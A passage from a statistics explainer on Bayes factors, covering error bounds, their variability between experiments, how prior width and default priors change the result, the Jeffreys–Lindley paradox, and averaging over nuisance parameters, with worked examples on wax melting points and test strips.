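If the Bayes factor was below 10 before the last head, it must be below 15 after it. The chance that a fair coin ever reaches 10:1 is therefore between 1 in 15 and 1 in 10. Someone who looks once, after ten flips, has a 1.1% chance of being misled. Looking after every flip, with no limit, raises that chance to at least 6.7% but never above 10%.

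Some journals set a threshold of 6 for Registered Reports, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 6, or 17%. The actual rate will usually be lower, but this limit is much less strict than the 2% that *Cortex* allows in ordinary tests.

A matching bound applies to false negatives, where the data favour the null by 6:1 although an effect exists. As *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* notes, this bound is an average over the prior on effect sizes, so the false negative rate for small effects can be much higher. The bound also leaves out studies that run out of participants before reaching either threshold.

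When the null is composite, the false-positive bound is also an average. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) applies the bound to trials where the null is that a drug has no effect or does harm, and the alternative is that it helps. The one-in-ten limit then holds on average over the null's prior. That prior includes very harmful drugs, whose trials almost never give 10:1 for a benefit, and nearly useless ones, whose trials reach 10:1 much more often.

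A drug with exactly zero effect has no such protection. If the prior is smooth around zero and the trial goes on long enough, the Bayes factor in the drug's favour is certain to pass 10, because the estimated effect, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any limit. Not every composite null is affected. Chugg and colleagues give the example of the Bayesian t-test, which keeps the full guarantee with its usual prior on the unknown spread of the data.

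### One in ten and one in eleven

If the null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. This differs from the chance that the null is true, which is 1 in 11 if the Bayes factor is exactly 10 and the prior odds were even.

One fair die in ten shows a 7 in both drawers, so the false-positive rate is the same. But the chance that a die showing 7 is fair is one in eleven (9%) in the drawer with ten loaded and ten fair dice, and ten in eleven (91%) in the drawer with ten loaded and 1,000 fair dice.

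Many of the results that pass the threshold can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose 100 weighted coins and 1,000 fair ones are each flipped ten times. About 24 weighted coins and 11 fair coins reach a Bayes factor of 10. The false-positive rate is only 1.1%, but 31% of the coins that pass are fair.

### How much Bayes factors vary between repeated experiments

The Bayes factor varies when someone repeats an experiment, because the data change, and the false-positive rate captures only one aspect of this variation. Several studies by physicists and astronomers have measured how much the Bayes factor varies.

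Jenkins compared two possible shapes for a simulated spectral line, Gaussian and Lorentzian, which differ mainly in the wings. His first data set gave odds of 335:1 for the Lorentzian, although the two best fits looked almost the same. Surprised, he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and the Bayes factors fell into every one of Jeffreys's grades. A threshold of 100, the boundary for "decisive" evidence, would have identified a true Lorentzian less than 40% of the time. False alarms were rare at every grade. At even prior odds, more than 90% of the results that passed the lowest boundary were correct.

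Turing already knew that Bayes factors vary this much. According to a memoir by Good, which Jenkins quotes, Turing assumed that the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor for a true hypothesis is normally distributed with mean μ. He found that its variance must then be 2μ, and that if the hypothesis is false, the mean is −μ and the variance is still 2μ.

Under Turing's assumption, if an experiment's average evidence is 10:1, the natural log of its Bayes factor has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1. About one such experiment in six gives a Bayes factor below 1.2, and about one in six gives more than 85. Around 14% favour the wrong hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of a Bayes factor of 10 or more in its favour is 1.6%. Under the same assumption, this chance can't be higher than 1.6% for a single look at the data, because weaker experiments seldom reach 10 and stronger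 ones are seldom misleading. Jenkins thinks the spread is generally comparable to the mean, but admits that he has no proof.

Keeley and Shafieloo (2021), in *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences*, ran a similar test in cosmology. They simulated 100 sets of future measurements from supernovae and a galaxy survey for each of three models of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. With realistic measurement errors, the Bayes factor always favoured the true model. When they made the errors ten times larger, the data could barely distinguish the models. In one comparison, the Bayes factor then exceeded 100 in favour of the true model in 15% of runs and in favour of the wrong model in 3%.

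That 3% exceeds the 1% limit that Markov's inequality gives for a threshold of 100. The excess could be chance, since it comes from only three runs in a hundred. But the limit also need not apply here, because it holds only on average over the prior, and Keeley and Shafieloo generated all their data from one setting of the true model's two unknown parameters. A scientist who wants the error rate for the actual universe can't assume that it equals the average.

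They also compared two models when a third was true, and in 10% of runs the Bayes factor exceeded 100 in favour of one of the two false models. Because the spread of Bayes factors differed so much between comparisons, they recommend simulating data for each new problem and checking where the Bayes factor from the real data falls among the simulated ones.

Amendola, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The distribution of Bayes' factor*, derived the spread of the Bayes factor mathematically for the common case of Gaussian noise and two linear models, one a special case of the other. They applied the method to 557 real supernovae, comparing the standard model of dark energy with one that has an extra parameter. With narrow priors, the Bayes factor was 1.5 in favour of the standard model, which is barely worth mentioning on Jeffreys's scale. With priors whose variance was a hundred times larger,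 the same data gave 8.6, which is substantial evidence.

Amendola and colleagues then simulated 100,000 data sets from each model. The two distributions of Bayes factors nearly coincided, so these supernovae don't provide enough information to distinguish the models, whichever prior the analyst uses. Widening an already wide prior shifts the real and simulated Bayes factors by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. They would therefore judge a Bayes factor by its place in the simulated distribution instead of using Jeffreys's grades.

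Nesseris and García-Bellido (2013), in *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison*, fitted polynomials to one made-up data set of 31 points drawn from a known curve. A polynomial with 4 parameters beat one with 14 by only about 3 to 1, which they thought was far too small a penalty for ten extra parameters. The Bayes factor also strongly favoured some polynomials over the curve that had generated the data.

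They blame the thresholds in Jeffreys's scale rather than the Bayes factor itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the labels wouldn't turn strong evidence for the wrong curve into evidence for the right one. Their priors may be a bigger problem. In one version of the test, they centred each flat prior on the best-fitting value and made it only three or seven times as wide as the fitting error. A prior like that already contains much of the answer, so the Bayes factor barely penalises an unnecessary parameter. They also used only one data set, so they couldn't measure how often such failures happen.

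### The reply that only the observed data count

Many Bayesians think these simulations address the wrong question. On their view, a Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the observed data, and it is not a random quantity once those data are in. Data that might have been observed but weren't are irrelevant. Chugg and colleagues list the irrelevance of unobserved data as a standard requirement for a measure of evidence in both the Bayesian and likelihood traditions. For the same reason, most Bayesians say that an experimenter's motive for stopping doesn't change what the Bayes factor means.

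Variation alone doesn't make a Bayes factor unreliable. If the prior odds are even and the models, noise and priors are all correct, results of 335:1 favor the right model 335 times out of 336, however widely the Bayes factors scatter from one data set to the next. The odds already account for misleading results. Jenkins's doubts about his own 335:1 were mostly about the models. An experimentalist would not trust tiny differences in the wings of a real spectral line, because real noise is often correlated and real backgrounds are not flat.

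This reply seems right about how to interpret a finished experiment, provided one of the hypotheses is at least nearly true. It doesn't help with planning one, because a team deciding how many stars to observe needs to know the chance of reaching 10:1, which can only be calculated from the spread of possible Bayes factors. It also doesn't help when both models are wrong, as in Keeley and Shafieloo's third comparison. Simulations can show that neither model would normally produce data like those observed, whereas a Bayes factor favours whichever model predicted the data less badly.

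### How researchers misread the number

Many researchers misinterpret the Bayes factor. A team of methodologists examined 167 articles, mainly in psychology, that used Bayes factors to test hypotheses. They found at least one questionable practice in 149 of them (89.2%) and at least two in 104.

The total includes fairly mild lapses, such as giving no reason for the choice of prior. The most relevant mistake here is reading the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, which occurred in 20.4% of the articles. A typical example was a report that the alternative hypothesis was twice as likely as the null because the Bayes factor was about 2. That is correct if the prior odds are even, and some authors may have assumed this without saying so. But if the prior odds are 1:10, a Bayes factor of 10 gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and this misreading puts it at 91%.

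Other mistakes were more common:

- 62.3% presented the Bayes factor as evidence for one hypothesis without mentioning the one it was up against.
- 35.3% went straight from the Bayes factor to a flat statement that an effect did or didn't exist.
- 29.9% said nothing about the priors they had used.

Some of this is probably shorthand, because writing "the data are six times as likely under this hypothesis as under that one" every time is tedious. The methodologists also suspect that habits from significance testing contribute, as do introductions to Bayesian statistics that describe it as giving the probability of a hypothesis, which a Bayes factor alone doesn't provide.

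### Strong evidence in psychology and its replications

Jeffreys expected that findings at 10:1 would survive further investigation. Replications in psychology provide a rough check. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported that fewer than half of the 100 published studies it repeated had replicated. Etz and Vandekerckhove calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the original studies and their replications, using the same prior for both.

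Of the original studies, 92% had reached statistical significance, but only 43% had a Bayes factor of 10 or more. Journals prefer to publish positive results, which makes the published evidence look stronger than it is, and correcting for this lowered the share to 26%, or 19 studies. In 46 of the 72 pairs (64%), neither the original study nor the replication provided strong evidence for or against an effect. Many of the apparent failures to replicate may have been due to weak evidence in the original studies.

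Of the 19 original studies that still had strong evidence after the correction, 8 had strong evidence again when replicated. Another replication reached a Bayes factor between 3 and 10, 7 were ambiguous and 3 leaned towards the null. Among the other 53 original studies, 7 replications gave strong evidence. Original studies with a Bayes factor of at least 10 were therefore more likely to reach 10 again in replication (42% compared with 13%), but fewer than half did.

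Sample size explains much of this. In all 18 pairs where only one study had strong evidence for an effect, that study had more participants. A small replication that fails to reach a Bayes factor of 10 doesn't show that the original was wrong.

No replication gave strong evidence for the null, but this result depends on the prior. Etz and Vandekerckhove's prior allowed for effects of many sizes, including ones close to zero, which are hard to tell from no effect. When Etz instead used each original result as the prior for its replication, about 20% of the replications strongly favoured the null.

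## How priors on a model's parameters change the Bayes factor

The psychology replications showed that a different prior can change the Bayes factor even when the data stay the same. The effect is easiest to follow in a test of whether one measured quantity is zero.

### Testing a measured effect against zero

Suppose a chemist measures how far an additive shifts the melting point of a wax. The average shift is 0.3 °C, with a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 0.1 °C, so it is three standard errors from zero (z = 3). Under the null hypothesis, the true shift is zero. Under the alternative, there is a shift, and its prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Let r be the width (standard deviation) of that prior, measured in standard errors. If r = 3, typical shifts under the alternative are about 0.3 °C in either direction.

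Each hypothesis now predicts a bell curve for z. If the null is true, z varies only because of measurement error, and its variance is 1. If the alternative is true, the unknown shift adds a variance of r², for a total of 1 + r². The height of a bell curve with variance v at the point z is proportional to v^(−1/2) × exp(−z²/2v). Dividing the alternative's height by the null's gives

BF10 = (1 + r²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × r²/(1 + r²)]

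| Prior width r | Typical shift expected under H1 | BF10 when z = 3 | Estimated shift if H1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 °C | 6.7 | 0.150 °C |
| 3 | 0.3 °C | 18 | 0.270 °C |
| 10 | 1 °C | 8.6 | 0.297 °C |
| 100 | 10 °C | 0.9 | 0.300 °C |

As r increases, the Bayes factor for the same measurement rises above the 10:1 threshold at r ≈ 1.3, peaks at 18.2 when r² = z² − 1, and falls below the threshold at r ≈ 8.4.

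A very narrow prior gives weak evidence because the alternative then predicts shifts too small to tell apart from none. A very wide prior also gives a low Bayes factor. The formula's exponential factor is larger when the alternative fits the data better, but it can't exceed exp(z²/2), the likelihood ratio for the single best-fitting shift, which is 90 here. The other factor is a penalty that is close to 1/r for wide priors, so at r = 100 the Bayes factor is about 90/100. Most of that prior's weight is on shifts of several degrees, which would almost never produce a measurement of 0.3 °C.

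Astronomers often call this an Occam penalty, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Thorngren and colleagues add that the penalty is only as well justified as the prior it depends on.

The problem is easy to miss because the estimated shift (last column) moves by only 0.003 °C between r = 10 and r = 100, while the Bayes factor falls tenfold. An estimate depends on the relative weights the prior gives to values near the data, and any wide prior is nearly flat there. The marginal likelihood also depends on the total weight the prior puts in that region. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) warns that a prior can strongly influence the Bayes factor even when there is enough data to make that prior irrelevant to the estimates.

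### What happens when researchers widen a prior

Thorngren and colleagues gave every parameter a bell-curve prior of width 2 and found a Bayes factor of 2,465 for a slope in their made-up data. When they widened all the priors to 1,000, the parameter estimates stayed largely the same, but the Bayes factor fell to 9.89. Jeffreys would have called the first result decisive, but the second falls short of his "strong" grade.

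Most of the priors were common to both models and penalised both, but the prior on the slope penalised only the model that had a slope. The 1/r rule predicts that a prior 500 times as wide makes the Bayes factor about 500 times smaller, but it actually became about 250 times smaller.

Narrowing a model's priors raises its marginal likelihood and weakens the penalty for extra parameters. Astronomers may do this to save time, because they often compute marginal likelihoods by nested sampling, which runs faster when the priors are narrow. Thorngren and colleagues worry that a researcher who sees unchanged parameter estimates might then report the original, wider priors as equivalent.

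*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (Yao and Gelman, 2020) compares two models of a yes-or-no outcome, one with a slope and one without, in units where the slope should be around 1. Widening the slope's prior from a scale of 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 100 but has essentially no effect on the estimated slope. Yao and Gelman concede that physicists, who understand their units, should be able to set a prior to within a factor of ten. But in a model with many parameters, smaller discrepancies in the priors multiply together.

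### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

As data accumulate, the standard error shrinks, so a prior with a fixed width in degrees becomes wider relative to the standard error and can become too wide.

Suppose a single measurement of the wax has a typical error of 1 °C, and the prior width is also 1 °C. With 100 measurements, the standard error is 0.1 °C and r is 10. With 10,000 measurements r is 100, and with a million it is 1,000. If all three experiments gave z = 3, the Bayes factors would be 8.6, 0.9 and 0.09. The three results would be equally strong by a significance test, each with a p-value of 0.003, but the Bayes factor from the largest experiment would favour the null by 11 to 1.

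This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For any significance threshold, a result from a large enough sample can be significant while the Bayes factor favours the null. The British statistician Dennis Lindley made the paradox famous in 1957 with an example in which a result is significant at the 5% level but the null still has a 95% posterior probability. With the wax prior and even prior odds, this happens at about 17,000 measurements.

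Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace the paradox to Jeffreys's 1935 paper and follow it through 16 articles and two books he had published by 1957. Lindley's 1957 formula left out the width of the prior, and the British statistician Maurice Bartlett corrected it that year.

Jeffreys didn't think the result was paradoxical. In the million-measurement experiment, the estimated shift is 0.003 °C. If there is no shift, an average three standard errors from zero is an unlikely coincidence. If the additive typically shifts the melting point by about 1 °C, a true shift within a few thousandths of a degree of zero is even less likely. "In each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence," he wrote. On this view, the wide prior corrects for choosing the shift after seeing the data. The best-fitting shift always fits at least as well as zero, so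 its advantage should be reduced to account for how many values it was chosen from.

Wagenmakers and Ly adapt an example from Good that needs no prior over a continuous range. A bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back. Results of 120 white in 200 draws, 429 in 780, and 9,690 in 19,000 each give a p-value of about 0.006. But the nearest alternative to five white balls is six. Between these two hypotheses, the first result favours six white balls by 56 to 1, the second is about even, and the third favours five by a factor of about 10^135. Only 51% of the draws were white in the third experiment, which is hard to explain if 60% of the balls are white.

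Some critics attribute the paradox to the null hypothesis of zero effect, since perhaps no additive leaves a melting point exactly unchanged. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that the paradox still arises if the sceptic expects smaller effects than the proponent does. If the sceptic expects shifts of about 0.01 °C rather than none, the data in the million-measurement experiment favour the sceptic's hypothesis over the 1 °C hypothesis by about 95 to 1.

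Bartlett suggested avoiding the paradox by narrowing the prior as the sample grows, because people who plan large studies presumably expect small effects. Jeffreys had already considered and rejected this idea in 1937. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the alternative would then come to resemble the null, so no amount of data could strongly support the null. They also point out that researchers collect large samples for other reasons, such as having the money.

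### Cut-offs that rise with the sample size

If evidence depends on the sample size, so should the number of standard errors that a researcher requires. In *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026) looked for the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on average when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. They found that its square grows as the natural logarithm of the number of observations, n. With even prior odds, this cut-off is the z at which the Bayes factor equals 1, which is approximately √(ln(πn/2)) for a common default prior.

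A Bayes factor of 10 needs a larger z. By the same formula, it adds 2 ln 10, or 4.6, to z².

| Observations | z for a Bayes factor of 1 | p-value at that z | z for a Bayes factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.024 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.46 | 0.0005 | 4.1 |

With 1,000 observations, the traditional cut-off of 1.96 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.8 in favour of the null. With fewer than about 30, the formula gives a cut-off below 1.96, but it is a large-sample approximation and is only rough for samples this small.

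Datta and colleagues stress that the square of the cut-off grows logarithmically with sample size in the same way for every smooth prior that gives values near the null some weight, and that the prior affects only a constant. But the constant matters at realistic sample sizes. Making the prior ten times as wide adds 4.6 to the square of the cut-off, as much as collecting a hundred times as many observations. At n = 1,000, this would raise the cut-off for a Bayes factor of 1 from 2.71 to about 3.5.

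### Why improper priors leave the Bayes factor undefined

An analyst who knows nothing about the shift might want to treat every value equally, which requires an improper prior. This usually does no harm in estimation, because the flat prior's constant height c cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior to integrate to one.

In a test against zero, c appears only in the alternative's marginal likelihood, so it doesn't cancel. For the wax, the Bayes factor is 22.6 × c. Setting c = 1 gives 22.6, or 41 if the chemist measures in degrees Fahrenheit, but there is no reason to choose c = 1. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) concludes that the Bayes factor is then "arbitrary and undefined".

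If a proper prior on the alternative's parameter is widened without limit, the Bayes factor for the alternative falls towards zero whatever the data are. Bartlett called this infinite support for the null a "silly answer". Jeffreys had reached the same result in 1935, noting that with no limit on the possible range, no number of observations could ever establish a difference.

The exception is a parameter that both hypotheses share, such as the size of the measurement error, because the same undefined constant then appears in both the numerator and denominator of the Bayes factor and cancels.

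### Default priors and what they assume

Objective Bayesians have proposed several ways to get a definite number without asking anyone for an opinion about the wax.

Jeffreys argued that a flat prior is wrong for testing because merely suggesting that a parameter is zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small. He instead chose the Cauchy curve, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, because it gives sensible results in two extreme cases. A single measurement of unknown precision should leave the odds unchanged, which requires a prior that is symmetric about zero. Several identical measurements, all different from zero, should rule out the null completely, which requires heavy tails. Half the Cauchy curve's weight lies within one "scale" of zero, and Jeffreys set the scale equal to the spread of a single measurement. Robert and colleagues call this scale arbitrary,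 and Jeffreys's two conditions don't determine it. The programs JASP and BayesFactor now use 0.707 times that spread.

**Unit-information priors and the BIC.** A unit-information prior contains as much information as one observation. In the wax example it is a bell curve of width 1 °C, so r is the square root of n. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, gives nearly the same answer without mentioning a prior. It is −2 times the log of the maximised likelihood, plus ln n for each parameter, and

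BF10 ≈ exp[(BIC of H0 − BIC of H1)/2]

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) derives the BIC by treating the prior as flat wherever the likelihood matters, then setting its width to roughly the error of one data point. The second step builds a particular prior into the BIC. For most other priors, the BIC is wrong by a factor that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. With a unit-information prior, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, according to a 1995 result by Kass and Wasserman described in *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021).

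**Intrinsic Bayes factors.** Berger and Luis Pericchi's 1996 method starts with an improper prior and updates it on a training sample of just enough observations to make it proper. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the rest of the data. The undefined constant cancels, but as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out, the Bayes factor then depends on which observations are used for training. In the wax example, one measurement is enough. Training on a measurement of 0 °C gives a Bayes factor of 9.0, and training on one of 2 °C gives 1.2. The usual solution is to average over all possible training samples.

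The averaged version can still make many mistakes. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) used it to choose between a Poisson and a geometric model for simulated count data. The averaged version nearly always chose correctly when the data were Poisson. In one setting with geometric data, it chose the wrong model for 43 of 100 data sets, even with 100 observations per data set, probably because the two models predict similar counts there.

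**Fractional Bayes factors**, which Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1995, train the prior on a fraction b of the whole likelihood instead of on particular observations. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013) considers them typically easier to use than the intrinsic method. However, the implied prior depends on b, as *Objective Bayes Covariate-Adjusted Sparse Graphical Model Selection* (2015) notes. For the wax, the fractional Bayes factor is √b × exp[(1 − b)z²/2], which is the normal-mean formula with b = 1/(1 + r²), so choosing a fraction is exactly equivalent to choosing a prior width.

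Applied to the same 100 wax measurements, with z = 3, the methods give these results:

| Method | Bayes factor for a shift |
|---|---|
| Cauchy prior, scale 1 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 0.707 | 8.6 |
| Unit-information prior | 8.6 |
| BIC | 9.0 |
| Intrinsic, averaged | about 6.2 |
| Fractional, b = 1/100 | 8.6 |
| Fractional, b = 1/10 | 18 |

The first six Bayes factors are between 6 and 9, all below the 10:1 threshold. They agree because each gives the prior roughly the information in one measurement, a shared convention that isn't based on knowledge of wax. A chemist who had good reason to expect shifts of about 0.3 °C would get a Bayes factor of 18 from the same data.

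### Opposite conclusions from the same data

In November 2025 the statistician Miodrag Lovric proved, in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, that the choice of width can reverse the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. If z is greater than 1, there is exactly one prior width at which the Bayes factor equals 1. Narrower priors favour an effect and wider ones favour the null. With k = r², this "flip point" satisfies

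(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z² k

Every result significant at the 5% level has a z of at least 1.96, so it has a flip point.

Lovric's main example has 50 observations and z = 2. The Bayes factor switches from favoring an effect to favoring the null when the prior width exceeds 0.99 standard deviations of one observation. A width of 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 1.2 for an effect, and a width of 1.5 gives 1.5 for the null. The software default, a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707, gives almost exactly 1.

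Jeffreys would have considered both Bayes factors barely worth mentioning, so calling these "opposite conclusions" overstates the problem. Strong evidence is much harder to reverse. With z = 3 and 50 observations, the Bayes factor favors the null only if the prior's width exceeds 12.7, and a researcher would need to expect effects more than twelve times the spread of the data to choose a prior that wide.

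In a second, more serious example, with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, a prior width of 0.05 gives 1.6 to 1 for an effect, 1.0 gives 10.4 to 1 for the null, and 2.0 gives 20.7 to 1 for the null. Lovric regards all these priors as defensible, but they are very different hypotheses, and the widest implies effects 40 times as large as the narrowest does. At this sample size, a researcher who uses the software default without considering the effect size gets 7.3 to 1 for the null.

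### A default prior applied to 71,126 trial results

How often do significance tests and default Bayes factors disagree in practice? Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor*, checked 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. Their shortcut needs only the p-value, the sample size and the number of parameters under test. For one parameter it is

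BF01 ≈ √n × exp[−(z²/2)(1 − 1/n)]

which corresponds to a unit-information prior. With a p-value of exactly 0.05, it favours the null in any trial with at least 43 participants.

Of the 30,790 results significant at the 5% level, 4,088 had a Bayes factor that favoured the null, and 487 favoured it by more than 3 to 1. Velidi and colleagues estimate that 35.5% of the significant results had a Bayes factor below 3 for an effect, which counts as anecdotal evidence on Lee and Wagenmakers's scale. In one trial, a training programme for primary-care staff appeared to lower patients' long-term blood sugar (p = 0.01), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by 3 to 1.

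Velidi and colleagues call the 4,088 results candidate false positives. They found that, across significance levels, the share of all results that were significant but had a Bayes factor favouring the null stayed close to the significance level. If every null were true, the share of false positives would also be close to that level.

But many of the nulls are evidently false, since 43% of the results were significant. A true null gives a nonsignificant result 95% of the time, and only 57% of the results were nonsignificant, so at most about 60% of the nulls can be true. At most roughly 2,100 of the 4,088, about half, can therefore be false positives, unless selective reporting has added more. Some of the rest are probably real but small effects in large trials. Others may come from trials that reported only "p < 0.05", which the analysis recorded as exactly 0.05.

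Defining n also requires judgement. For survival data, Velidi and colleagues counted only the patients whose outcome had occurred. For repeated measurements, they multiplied the number of participants by one less than the number of conditions.

### Robert's case against Bayes factors

Christian Robert, who co-wrote the study of Jeffreys's book, thinks testing should move away from Bayes factors altogether. In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, Robert (2015) argues that Jeffreys's argument for the default prior calls for heavy tails but gives no reason for a scale of 1, so the choice "involves arbitrariness to a rather high degree". He asked for a study of how the scale affects the Bayes factor, and Lovric's proof was a response.

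He is also unhappy that improper priors, which objective Bayesians routinely use for estimation, can't be used in most tests. The substitutes either use the data twice or, like the intrinsic method, split them artificially. He does not accept that two models can share a parameter in any precise sense. Adding a second explanatory variable to a regression usually changes the coefficient on the first, so the two models have the "same" parameter in name only.

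Robert's other main complaint is about how to interpret the Bayes factor. Jeffreys removed the prior odds from it, which also removed its direct connection to a posterior probability and to the consequences of mistakes. Robert thinks this is why Jeffreys could offer only a verbal scale. A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the conclusion is.

Some of these criticisms apply only when researchers report a Bayes factor without prior odds and losses. Someone who states both can calculate how large the Bayes factor must be to justify acting. The objection about the prior's scale is harder to answer, because the width of the prior affects the Bayes factor itself, whatever prior odds the reader chooses.

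Robert's alternative treats the data as a mixture in which each observation comes from the null model with probability α and from the alternative with probability 1 − α. The analyst estimates α, and if the estimate concentrates near 1, the data support the null. This approach lets the two models share an improper prior on common parameters, such as the measurement error. In simulations where the null was true, with samples of 10 to 500, the estimate of α approached 1 faster than the null's posterior probability did.

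However, the weight α isn't the probability that the null is true, so it can't be used as the odds in a decision. The additive either shifts the melting point or doesn't, and nobody thinks it does so in only 30% of the measurements.

### The prior as part of the hypothesis

Defenders of Bayes factors reply that a test of hypotheses should be sensitive to the prior. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, argue that the prior is an integral part of the model, so someone who specifies a different prior is asking a different question and ought to get a different answer. With r = 100, the alternative hypothesis is that the additive shifts the melting point by about 10 °C. On this view, the Bayes factor of 0.9 is correct because a shift of 0.3 °C fits that hypothesis poorly.

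This is convincing when the prior expresses what somebody believes. Thorngren and colleagues say that astronomers who detect planets from the wobble of stars have thought hard about their priors and can use Bayes factors with confidence, while those who study planetary atmospheres generally lack well-motivated priors. People usually choose very wide priors to avoid taking a position, and Yao and Gelman trace the problem to averaging over a parameter that nobody has really modelled. They also object to conventional priors, because they think a prior should describe a real population of possible effects.

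Bartoš and colleagues recommend building priors from theory, earlier data or expert opinion, then varying them to check that modest changes don't alter the conclusion. *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2018) proposes plotting the Bayes factor over a range of prior settings, so that readers can find the result for their own prior. López and colleagues do a minimal version of this by calculating a pair of Bayes factors for each case study.

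Such plots can take a long time to produce, because each prior setting normally requires fitting the model again, and one fit can take days. Bartoš and colleagues found a way to get the whole curve from one additional fit. They calculate the Bayes factor for one prior width in the usual way, then fit a model that treats the width as unknown, with every width in the range equally likely beforehand. The ratio of the posterior densities at two widths then equals the ratio of their Bayes factors. For the wax, the density at r = 10 would be 0.47 times the density at r = 3, so the Bayes factor would fall from 18 at r = 3 to 8.6 at r = 10.

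Using the curve, the chemist can report that the Bayes factor is above 10 for every prior width between about 0.13 and 0.84 °C. Readers who know about waxes can then judge whether to expect an additive of this kind to shift the melting point by that much.

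## Averaging over unknowns that both hypotheses share

The prior on the size of the wax's shift mattered so much because only the alternative hypothesis contained that parameter. Data often also depend on quantities that neither hypothesis is about, such as a star's noise or an instrument's sensitivity, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. The prior on a nuisance parameter usually does far less harm, provided that both hypotheses share the parameter and treat it alike.

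Suppose a water company wants to know whether a well is contaminated (H1) or clean (H0). An inspector dips a test strip and it turns blue. The strip came from either a box of sensitive strips or a box of less sensitive ones, and nobody wrote down which.

| Box | Chance of blue if contaminated | Chance of blue if clean | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Dull | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |

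To get a single Bayes factor, the company has to marginalise over the box. It averages each column, using the prior probabilities of the boxes as weights, and then divides. If the boxes are equally likely, the averages are 0.55 and 0.05, and the Bayes factor is 11. With u for the unknown and π(u) for its prior,

BF10 = ∫ P(D | u, H1) π(u) du / ∫ P(D | u, H0) π(u) du

The same π appears in the numerator and the denominator. According to Robert and colleagues, Jeffreys recommended this for nuisance parameters in general. *Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) adds the condition that u must have the same meaning under both hypotheses. The box of strips clearly meets this condition, but the regression coefficients that Christian Robert complained about, which change when another variable enters the model, may not.

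### The Bayes factor as a weighted average

The answer of 11 lies between the two Bayes factors, 10 and 20, but much closer to 10. The right weights for averaging them are the probabilities of the boxes after seeing the blue strip, calculated as if the well were clean. Weighting by the prior probabilities of the boxes instead gives 15, a mistake that Brümmer and Swart (2014) warn against in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, their work on recognising speakers from recordings.

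To see why, write BF(u) for the Bayes factor at a fixed u. By definition, P(D | u, H1) = BF(u) × P(D | u, H0). Putting this into the numerator gives

BF10 = ∫ BF(u) × [P(D | u, H0) π(u) / P(D | H0)] du

By Bayes' theorem, the part in square brackets is the posterior of u under H0, so

BF10 = ∫ BF(u) p(u | D, H0) du

If the well is clean, a blue strip is nine times as likely to come from the sensitive box as from the dull one. The weights are so 90% and 10%, and the averaged Bayes factor is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.

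Ommen and Saunders (2019), in *Reconciling the Bayes Factor and Likelihood Ratio*, derive this identity for forensic science and also show that 1/BF10 is the average of 1/BF(u), weighted by the posterior of u under H1. They apply it to trace elements in window glass, asking whether two sets of fragments came from the same pane. The shared unknowns describe how glass varies within and between windows. For fragments from the same pane, the Bayes factor was 779 with a prior based on one group of windows and 186 with a prior based on another. The likelihood ratio varied with the unknowns, and its 95% intervals under these two priors were 290 to 1,269 and 88 to 279. The choice of prior for shared unknowns can therefore change a Bayes factor by a factor of four, although both values here are far above 10.

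In some problems the shared prior doesn't matter. Suppose one road has eight accidents in a year and another has two, and the question is whether the roads are equally dangerous. The shared unknown, u, is the expected total for both roads. Robert and colleagues point out that in Jeffreys's version of this test the prior on the total cancels, whatever it is. BF(u) is the same at every u, so averaging it over any prior on u gives that same value. With an even prior on the first road's share of the accidents, the Bayes factor is 2.1 in favor of a difference, the same as for eight heads and two tails.

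The prior on u matters more when the best estimate of u differs between the two hypotheses. With plenty of data, the Bayes factor then includes a factor equal to the prior's height at one hypothesis's best estimate divided by its height at the other's.

Astronomers use the identity to save computing time. In *Searching beyond the fiducial stochastic gravitational wave background*, Deng, Siemens and Burnette (2025) look for extra signals in the arrival times of pulses from rotating stars. They fit the simpler model once to get samples from the posterior of its 42 parameters. For each sample, they draw values for the signal's 3 extra parameters from the prior and calculate the likelihood ratio. The average ratio estimates the Bayes factor. This is at least ten times as fast as a full analysis of the new model. It becomes unreliable when the signal is strong, because few samples then have values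 of u that fit the data well under the new model, and those few dominate the average.

### Why a minimum survives averaging

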